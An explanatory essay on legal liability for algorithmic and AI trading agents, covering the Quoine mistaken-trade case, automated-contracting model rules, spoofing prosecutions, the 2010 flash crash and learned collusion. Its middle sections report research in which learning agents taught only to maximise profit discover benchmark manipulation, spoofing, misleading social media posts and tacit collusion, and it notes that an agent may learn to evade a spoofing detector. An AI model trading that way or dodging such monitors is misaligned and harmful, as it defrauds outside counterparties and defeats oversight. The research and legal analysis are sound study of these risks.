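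If bitcoin had really collapsed overnight and every exchange had been quoting 10 bitcoin for one ether, the trades would have stood under either test. Boonen's motives would have been just as innocent, and a reasonable trader would have seen a genuine reason for the price.

Lord Mance's test is harder to apply to less extreme prices. On the same night, Pulsar bought some ether from other traders for 1 bitcoin, about 25 times the market rate, and some for 0.05 bitcoin, only a quarter above it. A reasonable trader would probably attribute the lower price to a thin market and might well recognise the higher one as the result of a breakdown. Somewhere between the two, trades stop being safe from reversal, and traders can't know exactly where. They may also have acted on a trade before it is reversed. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine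 reversed the trades, although nobody argued that this should prevent the reversal.

Lord Mance's result seems fairer in this case, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall it recognised as resulting from an error. For most trades, though, a published exchange rule would work better than either test. An exchange can say in advance how far from the market a price must be before it will cancel the trade, and everyone can program their agents accordingly.

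### Looking only at the programmer

It was easy to identify whose knowledge mattered at B2C2, because Boonen was the programmer, a director and one of its two human traders. At a larger firm, a risk manager might choose the deep price, a programmer might type it in and then leave, and a trader might be the first to notice that an exchange had failed. A court that looked only at the programmer could miss the person who knew most. The majority also referred to whoever is running the program, which helps, but they didn't explain how to combine what several people knew.

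The gap is wider with a consumer's agent. The company that trained the language model may never have thought about the price of ether, and the customer may have typed only "make me some money". But it would be strange to conclude that nobody relevant knew anything when the broker's staff might have watched the agent profit from broken exchanges for weeks.

### When nobody chose the price

Both courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could be said to have a mind of its own", but he declined to develop it himself. The majority thought existing law was adequate for now, and that legislators might intervene if algorithmic trading needed a more fundamental redesign.

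Suppose B2C2 had trained its agent by reinforcement learning, and the agent had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever the book was empty because this was occasionally very profitable in simulation. Boonen would have chosen only the reward and the simulated market, not the price, so he would have had no belief about the price and no reason for it.

A trained agent can be deterministic even if it developed its own responses. If its programmer freezes it after training and removes any randomness, it will ask for 10 bitcoin every time it sees the same empty order book, even though nobody decided that it should. The Singapore Court of Appeal took "deterministic" to mean that a program can't develop its own responses, so whether a program is deterministic isn't quite the right test.

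The majority's method could still work for some learning agents if judges asked what people knew about the agent's general behaviour. If Boonen had seen in testing that the agent made most of its money from other people's system failures, and had released it for that reason, he would have known about the relevant type of mistake and tried to exploit it. But if he had never tested for this, a court would have to decide what tests a reasonable programmer would have run, which is much closer to a negligence inquiry than to the majority's inquiry into what the programmer actually knew.

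Lord Mance's test doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the price and the market, regardless of where the price came from. It would be much less useful against an agent that had learned to take an extra one percent from customers of faulty exchanges, because no single trade would look like an obvious error.

### Treating the program as an agent in law

In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), the legal scholar Lauren Scholz proposed another way to deal with programs that their users can't interpret. Scholz thinks ordinary contract law can treat most programs as tools, but when a "black box" picks terms its user couldn't have predicted, it is hard to say that the user intended to agree to them. Scholz would treat such a program as the user's "constructive agent". By choosing to let it negotiate, the user shows an intention to be bound by the result, much as an employer can be bound by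 a contract that an employee signs.

Quoine cited Scholz's article at the trial, but the Singapore International Commercial Court declined to define the legal relationship between a program and the people who control it. Scholz's proposal gives a sensible answer to who is bound, because B2C2 would be bound by its program's sales even if the program had generated the price itself.

It is less clear how the proposal would deal with mistakes. The law generally treats what a human agent knows as known to the employer too. A human trader selling ether for B2C2 would have known that 10 bitcoin was an absurd price for one ether. B2C2's software stored values of $50 for an ether and $1,200 for a bitcoin, enough to work out that it was asking $12,000 for something worth $50. It never made the comparison, because Boonen used the figures only to limit the size of orders. The law on human agents doesn't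 settle whether B2C2 should count as knowing what its software could easily have calculated, because a person with both figures would notice the problem.

### The UN's model law

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact with or without changes. The Model Law, published with a guide to using it (UNCITRAL, 2025), covers both deterministic and non-deterministic programs. Its drafters considered a rule on how to determine the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but left this to judges.

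Article 7 deals with attribution, which links a program's actions to a person but doesn't settle who is liable. The parties can agree on a procedure for this. If they haven't, the action is attributed to whoever used the program for that purpose, and a court can't decide otherwise "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The guide treats programs as tools with no will of their own, so it reaches much the same result as Scholz without calling them agents.

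B2C2's sales would clearly be attributed to B2C2 under Article 7. The purchases are a little harder to attribute. Quoine designed and ran the program that made them, but it was buying ether to repay Pulsar's and Tomita's loans, and they had agreed to this when they borrowed. The guide tells courts to consider who deployed a program, who controlled it and who benefited. It also recognises that one person may use a program on another's behalf, so a court could still treat Pulsar and Tomita as the buyers, as the Singapore judges did. They couldn't get out of the purchases just by saying that the price had shocked them.

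Article 8 might let them out. It is optional, because some of the drafters' concerns were that a special rule could interfere with countries' existing law. Under this article, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's program if two conditions hold:

- the other side could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the party knew, or should have known, that the other side didn't expect it.

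Pulsar could probably meet the first condition. Someone who agrees to buy at the best available price should expect to pay a little over the market price in a thin market, but hardly 250 times as much. If a court decided that Quoine was the real user of the buying program, Quoine would find the condition harder to meet, since it had built the program without a price limit and might have expected it to buy at any price.

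The second condition brings back the disagreement between the majority and Lord Mance. B2C2 had no idea at 11:52 pm that Pulsar was buying anything, but it knew by the next morning that something had gone badly wrong. Article 8 doesn't specify which moment counts. Because its wording concerns whether B2C2 is entitled to "rely on" the purchase, it could support looking at the next morning, when B2C2 insisted on keeping the bitcoin. But the guide judges the first condition at the time of the action, and a court might do the same for the second.

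Another obstacle is that Article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. The guide accepts that traders can agree otherwise by signing up to a platform's rules, and B2C2 would point to Quoine's rule that filled orders were irreversible. If that argument succeeded, Quoine's customers would lose again because of Quoine's own terms.

Even so, Article 8 suits learning programs better than the majority's method does. It depends on what the two trading parties should have expected, so a court doesn't have to determine what a programmer believed about a price that no programmer chose. It also doesn't require proof that anyone meant to exploit a mistake. But the first condition creates a difficulty, because a user might argue that a highly unpredictable agent makes every strange trade impossible to expect. A court could reply that someone who chooses such an agent should expect strange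 trades. The second condition at least protects a counterparty who had no reason to suspect anything.

### Draft contract terms from Europe

Countries can take years to enact a model law, but businesses can change their contracts much sooner. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are preparing *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Two firms, or an online platform and its business users, could adopt these terms. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved.

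The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the result for the Quoine trades depends on which one applies. The first covers actions outside the limits set by the contract, so it would help Pulsar only if the contract had contained a suitable limit, for example on price. The second covers actions that the parties couldn't reasonably have expected, which probably include paying 250 times the market rate. The third covers actions that depart from the user's settings. It wouldn't help Pulsar, because the buying program was set to pay the best available price and did so.

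The draft also offers four rules for what happens next. Under the simplest, a firm isn't bound by its program's unexpected outcomes. Another lets the firm object promptly, after which both sides review the trade and may agree to cancel it, though B2C2 would presumably have refused to do so. The other two let a firm reject the outcome by giving prompt notice, and one of them also expressly lets it accept the outcome instead.

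These rules could suit two companies that trade with each other regularly and want to keep doing so. They look riskier for an anonymous exchange. Unlike Article 8, three of the four would let a firm reject a trade even if the other side had no reason to think anything was wrong. A firm whose agent unexpectedly bought a million shares could wait a few minutes, then keep them if the price rose or send a notice rejecting the trade if it fell. By then, the seller might have spent the money.

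## Programs that learn to manipulate prices without being told to

Boonen's beliefs decided whether B2C2 could keep its profit. Under US market manipulation law, a trader's intent can decide whether there was any wrongdoing. Someone who buys enough shares to raise the price has done nothing wrong if they simply wanted the shares, but may have committed a crime if they wanted to create a false price. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, explains that regulators and private investors must prove a manipulative act and scienter, which here means intent.

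It is hard to assign accountability when a trading agent learns by itself to manipulate a market, as several have done in simulations, because its programmer may have wanted only an honest profit.

### Two spoofing trials

Intent matters most clearly in the rule against spoofing. Since 2010, US law has banned futures traders from "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling an order is legal, and market makers do it all day as prices change, but a spoofer already intends to cancel the order when placing it.

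Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, hired a programmer in 2011 to build software that moved prices with false orders. The FCA later fined Coscia and charted one of the program's sequences, which Wellman reproduced in a 2016 talk. The program offered to buy 17 contracts at 115.86. Over the next quarter of a second it placed three much larger orders to sell, for 261 contracts in all, which made the price look likely to fall. The program bought its 17 contracts, and about 30 milliseconds later it had cancelled all three large orders. It then reversed the tactic, placing false orders to buy 309 contracts, and sold its 17 at 115.88. The whole sequence took about six-tenths of a second.

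A Chicago jury convicted Coscia in 2015, a judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). A person who uses a program to carry out a dishonest plan is as guilty as one who places the orders by hand. Prosecutors could prove Coscia's intent because the programmer testified that Coscia's instructions were to make the large orders work like a decoy. The program's design was also evidence, since it cancelled a large order if part of it traded.

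In 2019 the programmer Jitesh Thakkar was tried for conspiracy and for aiding and abetting spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Thakkar's company had written custom software for Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept sending an order to the back of the queue at its price, so the order was unlikely to trade. The defence argued that Thakkar had built what a customer ordered without knowing how the customer would use it. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy before the jury began deliberating, the jurors couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors then dropped the case.

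A programmer who knows that a customer plans to spoof, and sets out to help, can be guilty. Merely building a tool that is useful for spoofing isn't enough. Because the jury reached no verdict, the case doesn't settle how strongly a programmer must suspect the customer before suspicion counts as knowledge.

In both cases, a person had thought of the spoofing. If Coscia had instead asked for a program that learned to make money by trial and error, and it had learned to place the same orders, the programmer would have had no incriminating instructions to describe in court.

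### An arbitrage agent with more initiative

In *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017), Wellman and the finance professor Uday Rajan consider how this might happen. They start with an agent that does arbitrage (profiting from different prices for the same thing) and imagine it taking more and more initiative.

Wellman's talk describes four levels of trading agent behavior. At the first level, the agent watches several markets and trades when it finds a price difference. At the second, it widens the differences by deliberately moving prices, for example by spoofing. At the third, it creates new opportunities, perhaps by inventing financial products or splitting one market into several. At the fourth, it maliciously subverts markets.

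Suppose a share costs $30.00 on one exchange and sells for $30.01 on another, and the two trades together cost two cents a share. An agent at the lowest level does nothing. An agent at the next level might place large false buy orders on the second exchange to push the price there up to $30.05, then cancel them and make three cents a share. The instruction "make money from price differences" covers both agents, and the only difference is that the second has learned it can change a price as well as react to one.

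This suggests that programmers shouldn't count on a harmless goal to keep an agent harmless. In his talk, Wellman also proposed building public arbitrage agents as a precaution. These agents would search for opportunities but never trade, and their discoveries would warn everyone what private agents might be finding. One of the open questions on his slides was whether a program could learn manipulation automatically.

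### Losing trades that make money

Wellman, Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Barr answered that question in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, a 2021 draft. They studied benchmarks, which are published figures, such as a stock's closing price, that people use to settle other contracts.

The basic trick is to overpay on some trades to raise a price that determines a larger payment. Suppose 100,000 of a company's shares trade in a day at $50 each, and a fund has agreed to sell 400,000 shares to a buyer at that day's average price. If the fund's agent buys 20,000 of the day's shares at $52 instead of $50, the overpayment costs the fund $40,000 but raises the average price to $50.40. The fund then collects an extra $160,000 from the buyer, for a net gain of $120,000.

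If the agent buys k shares and overpays by d dollars on each, the overpayment costs k × d. When V shares trade in all, the average rises by k × d / V, and a contract covering H shares gains H × k × d / V. The trick therefore pays whenever

H > V

so long as the prices of other people's trades don't change. If the agent's buying pulls those prices up too, a smaller contract is enough.

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, had already built a market to test this. It had an ordinary order book and a single asset, worth about 100,000 units of simulated money on average. Ten background traders each had private reasons for wanting the asset and a noisy estimate of its value. Each came to the market about 50 times in a run of 10,000 time steps and placed orders for one unit at a time. No trader could hold a position of more than ten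 units, long or short. The benchmark was the average price of all trades.

One further trader, the manipulator, also had a holding that depended on the benchmark. Its total profit was

trading profit + h × benchmark

where h was either 40 or −40. With h at 40, every one-point rise in the benchmark was worth 40 points to the manipulator, and with h at −40, every one-point fall was.

In this version, the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy. It could shift the price of its orders by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that benefited it. The background traders also had five strategies to choose from. The researchers ran at least 50,000 simulations of each combination they examined, looking for one in which no trader would gain by switching strategies. In every market setting, they found such a combination with the manipulator shifting its orders by 2,500, or about 2.5 percent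 of the asset's average value. The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more than that from the benchmark.

In later experiments, Rauterberg writes, the researchers replaced the written strategy with one that agents learned through reinforcement learning. They trained agents separately with two methods, one that chose from a fixed set of actions and one that chose from a continuous range. The agents' only goal was total profit from their trading and their benchmark-linked holding. Under both methods, they learned to move the benchmark by trading heavily at a loss, then earn the money back on the holding. Rauterberg thinks a person who did this on purpose would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation.

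*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) compared written strategies with learned ones and found that the traders' combined gains rose with manipulation. The background traders did well because the manipulator kept offering them good prices, so hardly anyone in the market would have complained. The losers were outsiders on the other side of the benchmark, like the buyer who overpaid in the example above. These outsiders may never look at the trades that set the price.

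No one told these agents to manipulate anything, but their makers gave them a stake in the benchmark and the ability to move it, then rewarded them for their total profit. A programmer who understood that arrangement could have worked out the likely result by hand. The market in the experiments was much smaller than a real one, and its background traders followed simple rules, so the results can't show how often a real agent would find the same strategy or how much it would earn.

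### Pumping, spoofing and posting

Learning agents can also discover other kinds of manipulation. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) put one agent in a simulated market with 900 ordinary traders, who partly followed recent price trends. The agent had 800 chances to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta began with 10,000 random lists of 800 decisions, tested each in the market, kept the 400 most profitable and produced new lists by combining and altering them. After 1,500 rounds, or 15 million runs of the market, the best list began with a burst of buying. The price rose, the trend-followers kept it rising, and the agent sold to them at the higher price.

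Mizuta then repeated the training with prices that didn't respond to the agent's orders, as in backtesting, where a programmer tests a strategy on recorded prices. The agent couldn't learn to move prices because its orders had no effect on them. Instead, it bought shares that were cheap compared with their underlying value.

This creates a dilemma for a careful programmer. A simulator that reacts to orders is usually a better place to train an agent, because the agent learns that large orders are expensive, but it also learns that they change prices. An agent doesn't learn this from backtesting, but it could still learn it from the real market if it keeps learning after release.

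Mizuta's result is best read as proof that manipulation can emerge. The ordinary traders behaved identically in every run except where the agent's orders affected them, so the winning list was fitted to one market and would be useless in another. Mizuta also ran the full experiment only once.

Spoofing can emerge in a similar way. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out mathematically when a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing. Their market maker could place ordinary buy and sell orders of different sizes and had no separate action for spoofing. But a large order on one side followed by an order on the other has the same effect, because traders react to an unbalanced order book. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the orders at the best prices were mostly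 to buy as when they were mostly to sell.

Whether the algorithm would learn to spoof depended on how heavily its owner penalised it for holding a large inventory. For every stock the researchers examined, spoofing was the best strategy within a range of penalties, and a lower penalty would lead to more of it. A programmer might set the penalty with only the firm's appetite for risk in mind.

Cartea and colleagues also found that the market maker sometimes does better when its large, misleading order is filled. It can then unwind the position quickly because the order has attracted traders to the other side. The legal definition of spoofing requires an intent to cancel, which a court would have trouble finding here even if it were willing to treat the algorithm as having intentions.

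An agent can also mislead people with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) trained an agent to trade nine US securities in a simulation that replayed real Nasdaq orders. Each time it acted, the agent produced one number for how much to buy or sell and another for how positive a view of the stock to express. A language model turned the second number into a social media post. A simpler program read a sample of the posts in its feed and traded based on their tone.

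The agent was told only to maximise its reward, and it had no information about what either number did. When its posts reached the other trader, its average profit rose by 50 percent, from about $533 to $803 per stock per day, and the other trader's losses grew by 14 percent. One post falsely claimed that 10,000 Apple shares had been unloaded within minutes, and accused somebody else of a pump and dump, in which a person talks up a stock they own and then sells it.

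The 50 percent figure should be treated with some caution, because profit rose for seven of the nine securities, fell for the other two, and varied enormously from run to run. Byrd also didn't test an agent that posted at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning what to post. The victim was unusually easy to fool, since it couldn't learn to ignore the posts. But real traders can be fooled too. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes how a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon set off $500 billion of stock market losses within minutes.

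The most recent result concerns several agents at once. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji on agents that can plan ahead. When good news raised an asset's value, the agents pushed the price up further, then sold as it came back down, at the expense of traders who follow trends. Simpler agents, which only reacted to past outcomes, didn't do this. The planning agents never communicated, and nobody told them to cooperate. (Agents can also learn to collude by trading less aggressively, which is a separate problem.)

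Goldstein considers such experiments quite reliable guides to real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. A bigger worry is that the simulated market may not behave like a real one, even if the program behaves the same way in both.

### When nobody meant to do it

The agent at the fund that gained $120,000 could have learned the trick by itself, without anyone at the fund noticing. The programmer and the managers wanted profit. Under a rule that requires a human to have intended a false price, none of them would have manipulated the market, even though the buyer lost $160,000.

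In September 2023, Wellman warned the US Senate that it is unclear how laws based on intent apply to an algorithm that learns manipulation on its own (University of Michigan, 2023). He also called for a way to define what intent means for an AI, according to Michigan News Source.

That may be harder than it needs to be. The fund is morally accountable regardless of what anyone knew or intended, because it chose the agent's reward, gave it the contract and kept the money. It should at least explain what happened and repay the buyer.

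The legal gap also closes once somebody finds out what the agent is doing. Say a risk manager shows the head of trading in the third month that the agent loses money on its purchases every day and makes it back on the contract. If the head of trading understands why and says to leave it running, he or she is from then on knowingly using the program to create false prices, which gives a prosecutor a basis for a case. In the Quoine case, the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal also took into account what people learned while the program was running.

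But this gives the fund a reason not to ask where its profit comes from. A manager who never asks is legally safer than one who does, unless the law also penalises failing to ask.

### Rules that don't depend on intent

One solution is to define manipulation by what the trades do, as the EU's Market Abuse Regulation has largely done since 2016. The regulation covers trades that give false or misleading signals or fix a price at an artificial level, with an exception for people who had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. A regulator could apply it to the fund without finding anyone who planned the scheme.

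In December 2023 the US senator Mark Warner introduced the FAIRR Act, a bill partly inspired by the research on benchmarks. It would have kept the existing offences but, as Rauterberg explains, made anyone who deployed an AI system liable for its violations of securities law, without regulators having to prove scienter, unless the deployer had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

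Rauterberg observes that the bill would in effect have introduced a negligence standard. In the fund's case, a court would ask what a sensible firm does before giving a profit-seeking agent a contract that depends on a price the agent can move. Such a firm might train the agent on its trading profit alone, or stop it from trading while the benchmark is being set. The fund would have a weak defence if it had done neither, and a good one if it had done both and the agent had found some obscure way around them.

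Regulators could also charge the firm with failing to supervise its agent. Scopino wrote *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age* (2015) about futures markets while working for their US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), whose rules already require registered firms to supervise their business diligently. As in the case against Knight Capital, the regulator would need to prove only that the firm's oversight was poor.

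The duty to supervise applies only to those who must register, and not every firm with a trading program has to register. Scopino therefore wanted Congress and the CFTC to require registration from people who use automated systems with direct access to an exchange. He also proposed a scheme for identifying the systems and algorithms, which would help regulators trace a suspicious series of orders to a program and whoever was responsible for it.

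Supervision charges would probably work well against a firm that never looked at its agent's results. They are less satisfying for the victim, because a penalty paid to the government doesn't return the $160,000. They also treat serious manipulation as a lapse in paperwork, which may be fair if that is all the firm did wrong.

A smaller change would be to accept recklessness in place of intent. Most US courts already do this for ordinary securities fraud, where recklessness roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. The futures rules also forbid reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when many benchmarks are set. The standard does not fit spoofing, because nobody can recklessly intend to cancel an order. It would most clearly apply to a firm or manager who ignored a clear warning about the firm's own agent. It would not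 cover a manager who had arranged never to receive such warnings.

### Changing the reward and checking the orders

Regulators could also try to prevent agents from learning to manipulate prices. They might forbid rewards that combine trading profit with a holding the agent can influence, or require a penalty for placing and cancelling large orders. Cartea and colleagues' work suggests that even an ordinary setting such as the inventory penalty can affect whether an agent learns to manipulate.

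Byrd tried something like this in an earlier experiment, published in 2022 as *Learning Not to Spoof*. An agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof. Byrd separately trained a program to recognise sequences of spoofing orders, and used it to reduce the agent's reward whenever the agent seemed to be spoofing. The agent then stopped spoofing and earned less, but still made a profit.

This is encouraging, but an agent that loses reward when a detector flags spoofing has an incentive to find spoofing that the detector misses. The method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it offers little protection against a scheme nobody has thought of. A rule that prescribed particular rewards would soon be out of date. It seems better to make firms show that they have looked for manipulation and let them decide how to discourage it.

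Brokers and exchanges could act as gatekeepers, since every order passes through them. Rauterberg expects regulation to rely more on such intermediaries because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for regulators to pursue one case at a time. A broker could notice and cut off an agent that places thousands of large orders and cancels nearly all of them just after trading on the other side of the market.

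Benchmark manipulation is harder to spot. The fund's broker sees an agent that pays slightly too much for shares, which is foolish but legal. The contract that explains the purchases may be with a different firm or may be a private agreement that no broker sees. Only the fund is sure to know about both the purchases and the contract. National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading* reports a related worry from Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that nobody can fully audit trades made by algorithms. Cook added that AI is also improving the tools for detecting manipulation.

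### The honest trader with the same orders

The main objection to dropping the intent requirement is that honest and dishonest traders can place identical orders. A market maker may cancel most of its orders because prices keep moving. A pension fund may buy heavily just before the close because its clients want the closing price, and this may push that price up. Often only intent distinguishes these traders from manipulators. If the law ignored it, careful firms might avoid useful trading for fear of prosecution, and everybody else would find it harder to buy and sell.

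Manipulation can be difficult to prove. In 2011 the trading firm DRW held a large position in a type of interest rate future and repeatedly placed bids during the short period each day that determined the settlement price. The bids raised that price, and DRW made money. The CFTC sued for manipulation and lost in 2018. The judge found that the agency hadn't shown that the price was artificial. He accepted that DRW believed the contracts were worth even more than it was bidding, and that anyone could have taken the other side of its bids.

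From the outside, DRW's trading looked rather like that of the simulated agents. But DRW thought it was offering to buy something cheap, whereas the agents deliberately made purchases that were unprofitable without their benchmark holding. A rule based only on a trader's effect on the benchmark would treat the two alike.

An investigator can test whether a program made purchases to move a benchmark or for an ordinary reason by training another copy under the same conditions but without the holding tied to the benchmark. If the copy still makes the purchases, the original probably had an ordinary reason for them. If it doesn't, the purchases served to move the benchmark, whether or not a program can have purposes. This test is impossible with a human trader, and it is much more reliable than asking one what they were thinking. It requires a realistic simulated market and access to the agent's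 training, and it must be repeated several times because training involves chance.

The objection also has less force when the penalty is mild. It would be wrong to imprison a programmer for an accident, and serious crimes should still require intent. Making a firm give back money it gained from a false price is much less harsh. Rauterberg broadly favours this approach, with lighter sanctions for a wider range of harmful trading. Honest market makers would still need protection from repeated investigations, which a defence of reasonable care would partly provide.

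### Once the results are in print

Scienter aside, a firm might say that it could not have foreseen its agent's behaviour, but that claim was more believable in 2010 than it is now. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard modelled spoofing as something a reinforcement-learning program could learn. Mizuta's paper appeared in 2020 and the benchmark experiments followed soon afterwards. By 2023, both the OECD and the Dutch regulator had expressed concern about algorithms learning to manipulate markets. Barr, one of the four researchers behind the benchmark experiments, became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. He warned in a speech that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation (The National, 2025).

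A professional who trains an agent purely on profit should therefore expect manipulation as a kind of outcome, even if they can't predict the particular scheme. That foresight is often enough for negligence, but it doesn't establish intent, because knowing that some agents learn to spoof is different from wanting one's own agent to do it.

Recklessness falls somewhere in between, and depends largely on how closely the firm's agent resembles the ones in the papers. A paper about a simulated market with eleven traders is little warning to a firm whose agent buys index funds once a month, but a far better one to a firm whose agent holds a large contract on the closing price, trades in the last few minutes of the day and learned in a simulator that reacts to its orders. The second firm could easily check its agent by separating the profit on its trades from the profit on its contract. Steady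 losses on the trades alongside steady gains on the contract would need an explanation.

Nobody would expect a small investor who rents an agent to have read the experiments, and the investor usually can't see what reward the agent learned from. The published warnings therefore count mainly against the people who chose the reward.

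## Harm from many programs interacting: the 2010 flash crash and learned collusion

Some harm comes from the way many trading programs react to one another, so a firm can check its own agent for manipulation, find none, and still contribute to harm. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, although most of the programs involved were probably doing what their makers wanted. In more recent simulations, trading programs have learned to avoid competing with each other, much as a cartel would, without exchanging messages.

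### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. At 2:32 pm New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 futures contracts called E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so selling them protected the company against a further fall in the shares it owned. According to a joint SEC and CFTC staff report published that September and quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the company used a program with a target of selling 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

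Sellers often tie their pace to trading volume, because a busy market can usually absorb more. Over the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded each minute. At that rate the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in just under two and a half hours. But volume can rise without anyone wanting to own more contracts. If two firms pass the same contract back and forth ten times, the exchange counts ten trades, though somebody still has to keep the contract.

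High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, at first bought many of the fund's contracts, then tried to sell them, largely to one another. The staff report found that in 14 seconds, shortly before the market hit bottom, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, five times as fast as it would have on an ordinary day.

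By 2:45:28, less than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained in the E-mini order book. The exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The E-mini had lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4 percent in the next 23.

Some individual shares fell much further. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, repeat an account in which shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Many of the automated systems that normally offer to buy shares had paused because prices were moving so strangely. Some order books contained little except placeholder quotes, rather like Boonen's offer to sell ether for 10 bitcoin, from market makers who had to post a price but never expected anyone to accept it. Some small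 investors' stop orders turned into market orders and traded at these prices.

More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. The exchanges cancelled these trades under their rules for obvious errors, but an investor who had sold at a 55 percent discount could not get the trade cancelled.

### The dispute over the cause

The staff report gave the fund's program a central role, but the program can't have been enough to cause the crash by itself. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, counted 5.7 million contracts traded that day, so the fund's 75,000 were about 1.3 percent of the total. The program also sold more than half of its contracts after 2:45, while prices were rising.

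Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. In the three days before it, these traders made about 34 percent of the purchases that accepted an existing offer. Their share of the last 100 contracts bought this way before a price rise was almost 58 percent. They are very good at taking the last few contracts before a price changes. In a calm market this only speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it can deepen the fall and scare off slower traders who might have bought.

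Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, emphasise the links between markets. Arbitrage traders normally keep prices in different markets close together. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, the shares whose prices first drifted apart between markets were also the first to crash.

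In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, the London trader for whom Jitesh Thakkar had built custom software. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) sets out what Sarao later admitted. On the day of the crash, one of his programs kept very large sell orders a few price steps above the market for more than four hours. It changed the orders over 81,000 times to keep them from trading, and only 81 contracts traded. At times these orders made up more than a fifth of the sell orders in the book. Sarao agreed that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

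Aldrich and colleagues had already argued that Sarao probably didn't cause the crash. They examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had almost no relationship with what the price did next. His program had also cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. This is fairly strong evidence, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect on programs that looked for signals deep in the book. Sarao's admission adds little evidence against their view, since he made it while settling a case and had good reasons to agree.

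Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government catch other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He was guilty of spoofing whether or not it contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash wouldn't have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen it. If they are right, he was to blame for the false orders but not for the crash, which briefly wiped a trillion dollars off share prices.

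### What each programmer could have foreseen

The designer of the fund's program could have foreseen quite a lot. Trading volume tends to rise when traders are frightened, so a program that follows volume and ignores price will sell fastest when there are fewest willing buyers. According to the staff report, the same fund had made a similar sale within the previous year, using a mix of manual and automated trading, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it took about 20 minutes. A minimum price or duration would have been easy to add, and it would have served the fund's own interests, because the fund was getting worse and worse prices. But it is much easier to foresee that a fund may sell too cheaply than to foresee that Accenture shares will trade at a cent.

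It is harder to say what the high-frequency traders' programmers should have done differently. Each program was prudently designed to avoid holding too much in a falling market. Some systems paused, a precaution that a careful designer would build in, but thousands of shareholders lost money partly because so many systems paused at once. Dhanoa (2021) observes in *Making Mistakes with Machines* that the programs followed their code, and that the trouble might never have arisen with only one of them in the market.

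Since the 2010 flash crash, every professional has been able to foresee that other people's programs may all withdraw from the market together. This knowledge is less useful than a warning about one's own program, because it doesn't suggest a precaution that one firm can take. A firm that sets its program to keep buying after everyone else has stopped may lose a great deal of money, and the price will fall anyway, so even a careful programmer might let the program withdraw too.

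### Programs that learn not to compete

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which started much of the research on learned collusion. They had simple learning programs repeatedly set the prices of competing products. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

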